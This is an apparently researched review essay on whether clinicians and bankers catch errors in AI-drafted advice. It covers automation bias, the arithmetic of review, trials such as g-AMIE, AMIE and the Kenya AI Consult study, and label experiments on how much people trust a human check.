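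AI drafts also give reviewers more to read. In every study in Hu and colleagues' review that compared length, the drafts were longer than clinicians' own replies. In one pilot, doctors with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying. Time pressure doesn't always make people miss more errors, but it can make the errors worse. Rosbach and colleagues gave participants ten seconds for half of the images. There were 19 harmful reversals with the countdown and 19 without it, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it.

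Attention also fades, as Bainbridge warned, and *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of automation research, cites several studies that support this. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch a decision-support system's errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several other tasks, and when they are at the end of a shift. A doctor who clears a backlog of generally reliable AI drafts between phone calls after evening surgery meets all three conditions.

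### Why a better model can lower the catch rate

If people are worst at spotting errors in reliable systems, improving a system can make its remaining errors harder to catch. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring people's tendency to stop checking machines, cites an experiment that varied the reliability of an automated system. People detected more of the system's failures when it failed more often, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

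There is another reason to expect the same pattern, which applies even to a reviewer who never gets tired or bored. In the earlier example, the doctor was right on 90% of 1,000 questions, the model was right on 95%, and their mistakes were unrelated. If the questions have yes-or-no answers, the doctor is right in a smaller share of their disagreements as the model improves:

| Model's accuracy | Disagreements | Doctor right | Doctor's share |
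|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 260 | 180 | 69% |
| 95% | 140 | 45 | 32% |
| 99% | 108 | 9 | 8% |

A doctor who has only these figures to go on should keep their original answer when the model is 80% accurate and accept the model's when it is 95% accurate. The catch rate then falls from 90% to zero, but the number of wrong answers that get through also falls, from 100 (the doctor's own mistakes) to 50 (the model's). So a low catch rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless. To catch a very good model's errors without overriding its correct answers, the doctor needs a specific reason to doubt an answer, such as a test result that the model wasn't given.

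A falling catch rate is most worrying when a model gets only slightly better. If a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 answers and a reviewer catches 34% of them, 33 get through. If an improved version makes 40 errors, but the reviewer has begun to trust it and catches only 10%, 36 get through. If the improved version makes only 30 errors, no more than 30 can get through, even if the reviewer stops reading. An improvement that cuts the model's errors by a larger percentage than the old catch rate always leaves fewer errors after review, provided the reviewer doesn't add new ones. Whether reviewers add errors is a separate question from how many they catch, and it determines whether reviewed advice is better than the AI's own.

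### Experiments with deliberate errors

The errors from CORA and the pathology system occurred naturally, but other researchers plant errors so that they know exactly where the mistakes are. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to judge their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

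Physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given some flawed recommendations scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The second group received flawed recommendations in three of its six cases. If it did as well as the first group on the other three, its score on the flawed cases was about 28 points lower.

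That isn't all automation bias, though. The trial compared bad advice with good advice, and had no group without AI. Some of the gap may reflect help that the flawed recommendations failed to give, rather than right diagnoses that physicians abandoned. Nor did it have a group without the training, so it doesn't show that the course was useless, only that 20 hours of it left plenty of room for error. (A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested on-screen accuracy cues with 72 physicians.)

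In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments to test whether doctors learn which advice to distrust by seeing what happens to their patients. In the first, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with a made-up disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as not very sensitive. Physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were worthless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

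The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the favourable label and 56% of the others, so on average about 13 of the 30 patients with the unfavourable label went without a drug that worked. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, because that was the difference between the two recovery rates. They rated it 69.5 for the supposedly sensitive patients and 51 for the rest.

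In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect. Seventy percent of patients recovered whether they took it or not, so the correct rating was zero. The physicians rated it 67.6 for the supposedly sensitive patients and 47.2 for the others.

The way the physicians used the labels helps explain why they didn't learn. In the second experiment, they treated on average 23 or 24 of the 30 patients who had the favourable label and saw about 16 of those recover, which makes the drug look effective. Only six or seven untreated patients were left to show that most people got better anyway. A doctor who follows a system's advice can therefore have very little evidence about what would have happened otherwise. Learning is even harder for doctors who approve messages, since they may never hear the outcome, whereas these physicians saw it every time.

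The physicians in these experiments had no medical history to go on, and nobody had told them whether the AI system was experimental, so the results don't show that doctors can't learn from their patients. Vinas and colleagues think the physicians probably assumed that somebody had validated the system, as doctors usually would with a new system at work. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and took their word that they were doctors. Physicians' stated views about AI made no clear difference in the first experiment, where those who thought the system unreliable were about as likely as the others to follow its labels.

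Experiments like these are good evidence that competent professionals can accept wrong advice, but a hospital can't use them to predict how many errors its own doctors will miss. A doctor who sees three bad recommendations in six cases has good reason to become suspicious. At work, the same doctor might see one in a hundred, and attention can fade when errors are that rare. Doctors may also read more carefully when they know researchers are scoring their answers. In these respects, the experiments probably overestimate how well reviewers catch errors at work.

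In other respects, these experiments may make reviewers look worse than they are in practice. A doctor at work can open the patient's record, call the patient or ask a colleague, and has a real person to worry about. Later checks can also catch what the doctor misses, as when a pharmacist queries a dose. It isn't clear whether these differences outweigh the ones that make reviewers look better. Researchers who plant errors may also choose ones that are easier or harder to spot than those a model would make by itself. The models in these experiments are also no longer current, and newer ones may make fewer and subtler mistakes.

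Clinicians caught more errors in at least one study of ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of computer readings of electrocardiograms that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, which implies that they rejected about three-quarters of the errors, more than twice the catch rate in the CORA experiment. Still, 10% of cases led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The catch rate was probably higher in part because a clinician can check the reading against the heart tracing, whereas the evidence needed to check a drafted message may be in an old clinic note or only in the patient's memory.

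### What clinicians do with drafted messages

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed audit logs of how 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system handled AI-drafted replies to patients between October 2023 and August 2024. The professionals used 19.4% of the drafts. Better instructions to the model raised use from 12% to 20%.

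The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that got no reply. The 19.4% therefore presumably refers only to messages that got a reply, since otherwise nearly every reply would have started from a draft, which would not be low use. If so, only about 4% of all drafts were used in a reply, and the rest gave staff more to read. Even so, patients' wait for an answer fell by nearly 7%.

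Low use of AI drafts doesn't show that clinicians are detecting errors, because they may reject drafts for other reasons. Suppose a system writes 1,000 drafts, of which 70 are harmful, and clinicians choose 200 to use purely for their style. On average, 14 of those 200 will be harmful. The clinicians will have rejected the other 56 harmful drafts, an apparent catch rate of 80%, without noticing a single error. The share of harmful drafts among those they use is still 7%, the same as among all the drafts. If they were detecting errors, that share would be lower. An audit log of which drafts clinicians used isn't enough to calculate it, because the log doesn't show how many of those drafts were harmful.

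Clinicians have plenty of reasons to reject a draft that contains no errors. In the New York study, doctors preferred shorter drafts and support staff preferred more empathetic ones. The best evidence of how much taste matters comes from Seegmiller and colleagues at Dartmouth. Clinicians wrote all the replies in the study's 146,000 conversations themselves, so the conversations are not a record of doctors correcting AI drafts, although Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes the portal as one that drafts replies with AI. The hospital system did not allow the researchers' models to draft live messages, so the researchers generated drafts separately. They used nearly all of the conversations to train models, and tested the drafts on three sets of messages totalling 700.

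To estimate how much a clinician would have to edit, they trained another model to match sentences in each draft with sentences in a clinician's reply. They then calculated recall and precision. Recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains, so low recall means the clinician has a lot to add. Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep, so low precision means the clinician has a lot to delete. The average of the two is a rough estimate of how much editing the draft saves. This average was 26% for the best commercial model they tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with detailed instructions.

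The AI's result looks better when compared with a human's. The researchers had three experts answer the same 40 messages, then treated one expert's reply as a draft for another. This saved only 24% of the editing, so a clinician would rewrite about three-quarters of a qualified colleague's reply. The AI drafts contained more of what the clinician wanted to say (43%, against 25% for the colleague's reply) but also more that the clinician would delete. If clinicians disagree this much about what makes a good reply, heavy editing is weak evidence that a draft was wrong. Light editing doesn't prove that a draft was safe either, since a doctor can shorten a message and warm up its tone without correcting a wrong dose.

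Hu and colleagues' review of 23 studies does not report how many errors remain in the replies patients receive, although the studies regularly recommend human oversight as a safeguard. In one of them, the Mass General Brigham experiment, doctors judged that 7.1% of GPT-4's drafts could put the patient at risk if nobody edited them, and 0.6% could put the patient at risk of death. In another, a pilot, clinicians used 17.5% of drafts overall and only 2.6% with little or no editing.

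These figures allow a rough guess at how many risky drafts would reach patients. Suppose 7% of drafts in that pilot were risky and clinicians were no better than chance at avoiding them. Out of 1,000 drafts, clinicians would use 175, about 12 of them risky. They would send 26 of the 175 nearly unchanged, so about two risky drafts would reach patients even if clinicians fixed every risky draft they edited substantially. If their editing fixed none, all 12 would. The true number could be lower than two if clinicians recognised and discarded the worst drafts. The 7% may well be too high for an ordinary clinic's inbox, because it comes from invented messages about cancer, where a missed emergency is more likely than in a request to renew a prescription.

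## Is reviewed advice better than the AI's own?

Studies of whether review improves an AI system's advice are easy to misread, because "people do better with AI" can mean three different things:

- People with AI do better than people alone. This tells a clinic that the AI system helps its doctors.
- People with AI do better than the AI alone. This tells a patient that a doctor's review improves on what the system would have told her directly.
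- People with AI do better than either does alone. This is the hardest to achieve and the best reason to have both.

Suppose doctors alone get 70% of cases right, an AI system gets 90%, and doctors using the system get 80%. A journalist could truthfully report that AI makes doctors more accurate, even though the doctors' review makes the AI's advice less accurate. If doctors alone got 90% and the AI got 70%, review would improve the AI's advice, but patients would do better still if the doctors never saw that advice.

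### Trials with written cases

In a 2024 trial, Goh and colleagues asked physicians to diagnose written cases, some with GPT-4 and some with only conventional resources. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Consilium* that access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to the physicians' scores, although GPT-4 did very well alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found something similar well beyond medicine in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better.

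One explanation for Goh's result was that the physicians didn't know how to use a chatbot well. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing how physician and AI worked together, while keeping the same cases and scoring scheme. Seventy US physicians had an hour for up to six cases. A customised version of GPT-4 analysed each case either before or after the physician did, then produced a table of where the two agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis. Physicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when the AI's opinion came second and 85% when it came first. The AI's own answers scored 87%.

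Newer trials show that physicians can gain a good deal from AI when someone designs the workflow for it. Everett and colleagues credit the design, because GPT-4 alone did about equally well in their trial and the earlier one. Practice may also have helped, since 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in theirs. But the physicians using AI still didn't beat the AI alone. The gap was small enough to be chance, and the AI's score came from only 30 answers, so the trial could have missed a real difference of a few points in either direction.

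The gap was much wider in a test of treatment plans for complex lung cancer. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, had 250 physicians write plans for nine cases each, three of them with help from an AI system called MCE. Senior specialists had listed what a good plan for each case should cover, and each plan was scored out of 100 on how fully it covered that list. MCE's own plans were shorter but scored about 19 points higher than the plans physicians wrote with its help. The score depends on what a plan states, so it may underrate a physician who thought of something but didn't write it down. Some of the paper's authors work for MCE's developer.

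| Study | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, written cases (medians) | 74% | no significant gain | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, same cases | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues (CORA), dermatology questions | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, lung cancer plans (points) | 53 | 66 | about 85 |

In the last three studies, the physicians moved about 40% to 80% of the way from their own score to the AI's. A different team, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), pooled the research in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*. In studies that compared people alone, AI alone and people with AI, they found that people with AI did not consistently beat AI alone, though they call the evidence preliminary. There is one similar result from finance, a German bank experiment in which bankers' review made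 no statistically significant difference to the accuracy of AI advice.

Everett and colleagues also found that when the AI's opinion came second, physicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. The AI therefore improved physicians' answers more often than it worsened them, but judging review requires knowing how often physicians improved or worsened the AI's answers.

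### A physician edits the AI's plan

Vedadi and colleagues used 60 invented cases to test g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients but leaves all advice for a physician to edit and authorise. Actors played each case once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care doctor who had only a few years' experience, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers also had to withhold advice. A more experienced doctor then edited each write-up without knowing who or what had produced it, under instructions to act as if responsible for the patient. Independent physicians graded the write-ups before and after editing.

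g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases, according to an automated rater that had the correct answers. The figure was 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the less experienced doctors. g-AMIE also asked 64% of the questions that examiners had listed as important for spotting serious illness, and neither human group asked more than 52%.

The overseeing doctors' edits rarely improved g-AMIE's diagnoses. Out of 60 cases, the edits improved the diagnoses in 4, worsened them in 13 and left their quality about the same in 43. The same overseers improved the diagnoses in 12 of the less experienced doctors' cases and 10 of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants', so they were able to improve a diagnosis, but g-AMIE's had less room for improvement and were easier to make worse.

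The harm may be smaller than it looks. If edits that changed the quality were equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about one time in twenty. Vedadi and colleagues also mention regression to the mean. Grades vary by chance, so a write-up with an unusually high first grade will tend to get a lower second one whatever the doctor does to it. The graders and editors may also have wanted different things from a note, since some editors had billing or the next doctor in mind.

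The doctors' edits improved g-AMIE's recommendations for follow-up but made its choice of tests worse. The doctors consistently corrected details that g-AMIE got wrong in its summary of the interview. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely than it should have. But the graders thought the doctor had failed to edit the patient's message appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

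Review took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full consultation by text. The saving is real but limited, since it would let a doctor see about two-thirds more patients in the same time. The consultation times also came from an earlier study, not from a group in this one. Doctors found reviewing tiring, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long.

Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the arrangement around the AI and that it probably makes clinicians look worse than they are. The doctors had no training in it and couldn't question the patient, only approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The patients were actors with scripted illnesses, who are easier to interview than real patients, and a real patient's correct diagnosis isn't known in advance. With practice and a better interface, the same doctors might well have made fewer of the AI's diagnoses worse.

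### What a reviewer needs in order to add accuracy

Leave aside how far recipients rely on the advice, and count every wrong answer as harmful. With e, c and s as before (the AI's error rate, the catch rate and the spoil rate), review then raises accuracy only if

c/s > (1 − e)/e

Reviewed advice is more accurate than the AI's own only if the reviewer's chance of fixing a wrong answer, divided by their chance of spoiling a right one, is greater than the odds that the AI is right. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 4 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If it is right 95% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely.

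The CORA physicians fell short. They ended up right on 31 of the system's 92 errors and wrong on 67 of its 644 correct answers, which makes them about three times likelier to fix an answer than to spoil one when they needed to be seven times likelier. (Many of the 67 were cases where a physician stuck to a wrong answer, which has the same effect as spoiling a draft.)

Reviewers can get a far better ratio if they have information that the model lacks. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and gets 50 wrong, 20 of them because it wasn't given a fact in the patient's record. A doctor reads the record, fixes 18 of those 20, wrongly changes 2 good answers and leaves the rest alone. Accuracy rises from 95% to 96.6%. The doctor catches only 36% of the errors, hardly better than the CORA physicians, but is about 170 times more likely to fix a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. The doctor could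 do this even as a much weaker diagnostician than the model.

Most of the trials described so far removed that advantage by giving the human no information that the AI lacked. Everett and colleagues gave physicians and the AI the same written history, examination findings and test results. The doctors who reviewed g-AMIE's work read a transcript of an interview that g-AMIE had conducted. In both trials, the doctors could offer little except a second judgement on the same facts, so it's unsurprising that they contributed little. In a working clinic, though, a doctor may have examined the patient or may remember how she reacted to a drug last year.

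A second judgement can still help if it is independent. People drift towards an AI's answer once they have seen it, as the previous section described. Everett and colleagues found that GPT-4 also drifted towards physicians' answers, even though they had instructed it to analyse the case by itself first. When it could see a physician's three diagnoses, its own list included all of them in 48% of a sample of cases. When it answered first, its list included all three diagnoses that a physician had reached independently in only 3%. A doctor who types in a suspicion and then asks for a second opinion may therefore mistake a repetition of that suspicion for independent confirmation.

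Several doctors may add more to an AI's advice than one doctor does. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions*, a trade press report, describes a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues in which clinicians' pooled suggestions improved AI models' rankings of possible diagnoses. Pooling presumably helps because individual mistakes partly cancel out. It is also expensive, so a patient with a routine question, such as one about vitamins, won't get a panel of doctors.

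Reviewers also have to know when to apply their own knowledge. It helps to know where a particular system is weak, because its accuracy varies from one kind of question to another. Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* describes MIRA, an AI agent that worked through hundreds of real emergency department cases in a simulated record system. It matched or beat physicians on many conditions, but not all. A doctor who overruled MIRA only on the conditions where physicians do better could raise its accuracy, but overruling it equally often on every condition would probably lower it.

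### Trials in working clinics

A large trial in Kenya, in which an AI checked clinicians' work, shows how hard it is during a normal working day to tell which of two opinions is right. The system, AI Consult, is built on GPT-4o. It reads a clinician's notes as they type and shows a green, yellow or red alert. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study in the same clinics, describes a case in which a red alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

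In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Kenya to work with or without a generative AI system that supports clinical decisions. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. An expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts from the system and judged about 92% definitely or mostly sound and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged their response unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

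Clinicians flatly rejected good advice less often than seven times in ten. They ignored only 232 of the alerts and fully followed 195, so they must have partly followed the advice in at least 289 of the 716 unjustified responses. The panel also had no patients waiting, whereas the typical consultation lasted 11 minutes. Even so, these clinicians often didn't make good use of sound advice. Clinicians who can't reliably recognise sound advice about their own plans may not be much better at spotting unsound advice in an AI's plan.

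The trial found no clear difference in patient outcomes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the system, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Experts rated the AI group's diagnoses, notes and treatment plans as better, but with about 98% of patients doing well in both groups, better plans had few failures to prevent. Ranji distinguished between the process of care and its outcome in this way, and the distinction is a reason for caution about every study here that grades plans on paper. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, said the findings still need testing in richer countries.

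The Kenya trial compared clinicians with AI to clinicians without it, so it can't show whether the clinicians improved on the AI. A smaller study in Boston comes closer to answering that. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients with urgent care appointments first chatted with AMIE, a close relative of g-AMIE that does tell patients what might be wrong. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk, but none had to. Within five days the patient saw a primary care clinician, who had received the transcript.

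Eight weeks later, the researchers worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. Among the 98 patients who had kept their appointments, AMIE had ranked that diagnosis first in 56% of cases, in its top three in 75% and somewhere on its list in 90%. Physicians who didn't know whether AMIE or a clinician had produced the diagnoses and plans rated both about equally overall, with no significant difference in safety. But they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. One would expect this, because the clinicians could examine the patient, open the record and consider what their clinic could arrange, while AMIE had only the chat.

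The study doesn't cleanly compare people with AI, because AMIE influenced some of the clinicians' plans. In the 60 cases where clinicians returned a survey, they had read AMIE's transcript or summary in 44, and in 57% of those 44 they thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so it often depended on the judgement of a clinician who might have seen AMIE's list of diagnoses. This could make AMIE look more accurate than it was. The study also excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints.

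Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a larger trial with the US healthcare provider Included Health. The trial will compare conversational AI with standard practice for real patients. To isolate the effect of human review, a trial would also need a group of patients who get the AI's advice unchecked, and an ethics committee might reasonably refuse to allow that for anything serious.

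### Errors too rare to show up in an average

Supporters of review can reply that average accuracy is the wrong measure, because it counts a missed heart attack and an unnecessary blood test as one error each. Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers with 48 minor errors and 2 severe ones. A reviewer stops both severe errors and fixes 10 minor ones, but introduces 30 new minor ones. Accuracy falls from 95% to 93.2%. But if a severe error does as much harm as 50 minor ones, total harm falls from the equivalent of 148 minor errors to 68.

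None of these trials could rule out rare lethal mistakes. If a system makes one in every 1,000 cases, a study with 60 cases has only a 6% chance of including one. Boston's 100 chats had no safety stops, but the true rate could still be about 3%, which would be alarming in a service with a million users. The Kenya trial was far larger and recorded 14 deaths or hospitalisations in the AI group and 17 in the other. The researchers' simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in such events would require more than 100,000 patients.

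The reply depends on reviewers being better at catching severe errors than minor ones, and the evidence for that is limited but encouraging. Doctors who edited g-AMIE's write-ups often added advice to move the patient to a higher level of care. In Boston, the supervising physicians spoke up about three of the chats. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's mistake of treating a past operation as upcoming. Two of the three interventions therefore concerned possible emergencies, though the patient in the first case turned out not to have the emergency condition.

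On the other hand, most of the worst drafts in the Mass General Brigham experiment were dangerous because they left something out, and reviewers easily miss omissions. Reviewers can also introduce severe errors. Many of the edits to g-AMIE's notes shortened them, and a doctor who trims a long message could cut a warning that the patient needed.

If review helps mainly by preventing rare disasters, reviewers should probably edit less. A doctor who checked g-AMIE's drafts only for missed emergencies and dangerous treatments, without changing its list of diagnoses, could have kept much of the protection and avoided most of the 13 cases in which editing made the diagnoses worse.

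## Does a human name raise trust by more than the check deserves?

A human name raised trust by more than the check deserved in at least one realistic setting. Customers of a German savings bank were more likely to follow investment advice from a banker who had worked with an AI system than the same advice from the AI alone, although the bankers hadn't made the AI's advice more accurate. But in a large experiment on medical advice, reading that a doctor had revised a chatbot's answers didn't make people trust them more. The effect seems to depend largely on whether the label presents the person or the AI as the main author.

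### The savings bank experiment

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. The researchers trained a neural network on just over a million past loans from a peer-to-peer lending platform to predict whether a borrower would default, using seven facts about the loan, such as its interest rate and the borrower's income. The network was right about 73% of the time on loans outside its training data. For each loan, it gave a risk rating on a seven-level scale and a recommendation to invest or not.

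In the first stage, 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans. For each loan, they made a recommendation, saw the AI's risk rating and then made a final recommendation, with a cash reward for getting it right. The share of their recommendations that matched the AI's rose from about 58% to 70%, so they used the AI's rating without simply copying it. Their final recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). The bankers saw the same seven facts as the AI, so they had no extra information to help them improve on it.

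In the second stage, in October and November 2021, research assistants approached customers in two branches. The final analysis covers 130 of them. For each of ten loans, a customer had €100 to invest or keep, and at least one customer in ten would receive the real outcome of one decision. Customers decided on all ten loans alone, then received advice and decided again. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups:

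- 45 received the AI's advice.
- 42 received advice from a bank manager who had worked with the AI and had the final say.
- 43 received exactly the same advice as the second group, but the description mentioned only the bank manager.

The advice from the "bank manager" was really the most common advice among the bankers who had assessed each loan.

On four of the ten loans, the AI and the bankers gave identical ratings and recommendations, so customers in the first two groups saw the same advice under different names. Their final decisions matched the advice 79.2% of the time when it came from a banker with AI and 68.3% when it came from the AI. Adjusting for customers' first decisions, their age and other differences raised the estimated gap to 15.5 percentage points.

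The customers' first decisions make the gap look more striking. On these four loans, 68.9% of decisions in the AI group already matched the advice before customers saw it, and seeing it brought no net increase in agreement. In the banker group, agreement rose from 65.5% to 79.2%. But customers did move towards the advice overall, with agreement rising from 52% to 67% across all ten loans and all three groups.

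Yang and colleagues also report that customers with a banker earned about 45% more than those with the AI alone. That figure comes from a logarithmic scale on which losing the whole €100 counts very heavily, so the gain in euros was probably much smaller. More importantly, the estimate comes almost entirely from four loans on which customers got the same advice with or without a banker, because the regression gives each combination of loan and advice its own baseline. The advice on all four was right, and customers gained because a banker's name made them follow it more often. The experiment doesn't show how much more often they would have followed bad advice, and the researchers warn that a human in the loop could mislead customers when the advice is poor.

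### Why customers followed the banker

Customers in the third group, whose description left out the AI, followed the advice about 5 points more often than those who knew about the AI, a difference that could be chance. If customers had been following the advice because they thought a banker and an AI together would be more accurate than an AI alone, the third group should have followed it less often.

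The banker's name raised agreement with the advice by 21 points on loans that the advice rated high-risk and by 9 points on the others, though the smaller increase could be chance. Yang and colleagues explain the larger effect on high-risk loans with the elaboration likelihood model. In this theory of persuasion, people can judge a message by its content or by cues such as who is speaking, and they rely more on the cues when a decision is complex or uncertain.

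Another possible explanation is that customers pay more attention when a banker tells them not to buy something. Of the four loans with identical advice, the two risky ones came with advice not to invest and the two safer ones with advice to invest.

The descriptions of the advisers also differed. Customers in both banker groups read that the manager's commission gave no incentive to mislead them, while customers in the AI group read nothing comparable. To remove differences like this, the researchers ran an online experiment in 2024 and analysed data from 87 participants. The two descriptions were now similar in length, and everyone received the same advice on all ten loans and read that it was right about 70% of the time. Participants followed the banker with AI in 71% of decisions and the AI in 65%. The adjusted gap was 7 percentage points, about half the gap in the branches.

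That smaller gap is better evidence that a human name can lead people to rely on advice more than they should, because the participants had read that both advisers were equally accurate. The effect is still modest, and the sample is small.

The online experiment suggests the reason is emotional trust, meaning how comfortable and content people feel relying on an adviser. Among participants who were unsure of their own decisions, those with a banker reported more emotional trust, and people who reported more of it followed the advice more often. Beliefs about accuracy seemed to matter less. Before learning who would advise them, participants guessed on average that a banker with AI would be right 76% of the time, an AI 69% and a banker alone 65%, but these guesses didn't predict how closely they followed the advice.

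The question isn't settled. Participants reported their feelings only after making their decisions, and people who have just followed an adviser may say they felt comfortable doing so. The questions about the adviser's expertise should have picked up a more reasoned kind of trust, but the answers to them weren't very consistent with one another. The lack of an effect on that scale is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

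### Labels on medical advice

Experiments on medical advice seem to contradict the bank's result. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, ran two label experiments, in which people see the same advice attributed to different sources. A total of 2,280 participants read four short exchanges between a patient and an online service, on subjects such as giving up smoking and acid reflux. ChatGPT had drafted the answers and a physician had edited them, but the labels attributed them to a human physician, AI, or both.

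Participants rated answers labelled "human" as more reliable and empathetic than those labelled "AI", and in the second study they were also more willing to follow them. Answers labelled "human + AI" did no better than those labelled "AI". The differences were small, a little over a quarter of a standard deviation in the first study. The label made no difference to how easy people found the answers to understand, and no clear difference to how many people saved a link to the service.

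Part of the conflict disappears when a human who uses AI is compared with AI alone. People usually trust a human who uses AI somewhat less than one who works without it. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic if the description mentioned any use of AI, even for administration. But a patient whose alternative is a chatbot needs to know what a human adds to AI, and most of the evidence on that question agrees with the bank's evidence.

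Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to choose between pairs of imaginary visits about a rash. An AI system made the initial diagnosis in every visit. A clinician's presence made people 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit. That is about the same as the effect of an AI performing as well as a general practitioner rather than worse (19.1 points), and less than the effect of an AI outperforming a specialist (32.5 points). Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration added 11.1 points.

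A clinician who is present can also examine the rash and answer questions, so the 18.4 points don't measure the value of a check alone. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, come closer to isolating that value. They showed 340 US patients different labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Saying that a healthcare provider had verified the results raised the chance that people would trust the device by 15.5 points and the chance that they would accept it by 17.9. High rather than low accuracy raised trust by 16.6 points, about as much as provider verification did. Among people aged 55 or over, verification raised acceptance by 30 points.

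Less detailed evidence also supports this. In *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Creating Clinical Research*, a survey about documents for patients in clinical trials, respondents trusted AI without human involvement least and humans working alone most. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a rapid review, cites three studies in which patients were more likely to trust an AI system if their clinical team endorsed it.

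### Who seems to be the author

The wording of the label may explain why people trusted the "human + AI" answers no more than a chatbot's. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, showed 505 US adults 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a logical fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Participants read that the comments were by a human, by AI, by a "human with AI assistance" or by "AI with human assistance", or saw no label. They trusted the human with AI assistance more than AI alone, but trusted the AI with human assistance no more than AI alone. They took "human with AI assistance" to mean that AI had polished a person's ideas, and "AI with human assistance" to mean that a person had refined AI's ideas.

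The other experiments fit this pattern reasonably well. In the second study by Reis and colleagues, the combined source was "an AI-supported chatbot, revised and supplemented by a licensed medical doctor", which makes the chatbot the author. The bank's customers read that the manager always decided on the final recommendation. The table shows how advice from a person and AI together compared with each alternative.

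| Study | Against a human alone | Against AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, investments | No clear difference | Followed more |
| Reis and colleagues, medical answers | Trusted less | No clear difference |
| Nahar and colleagues, human with AI assistance | No clear difference | Trusted more |
| Nahar and colleagues, AI with human assistance | Trusted less | No clear difference |
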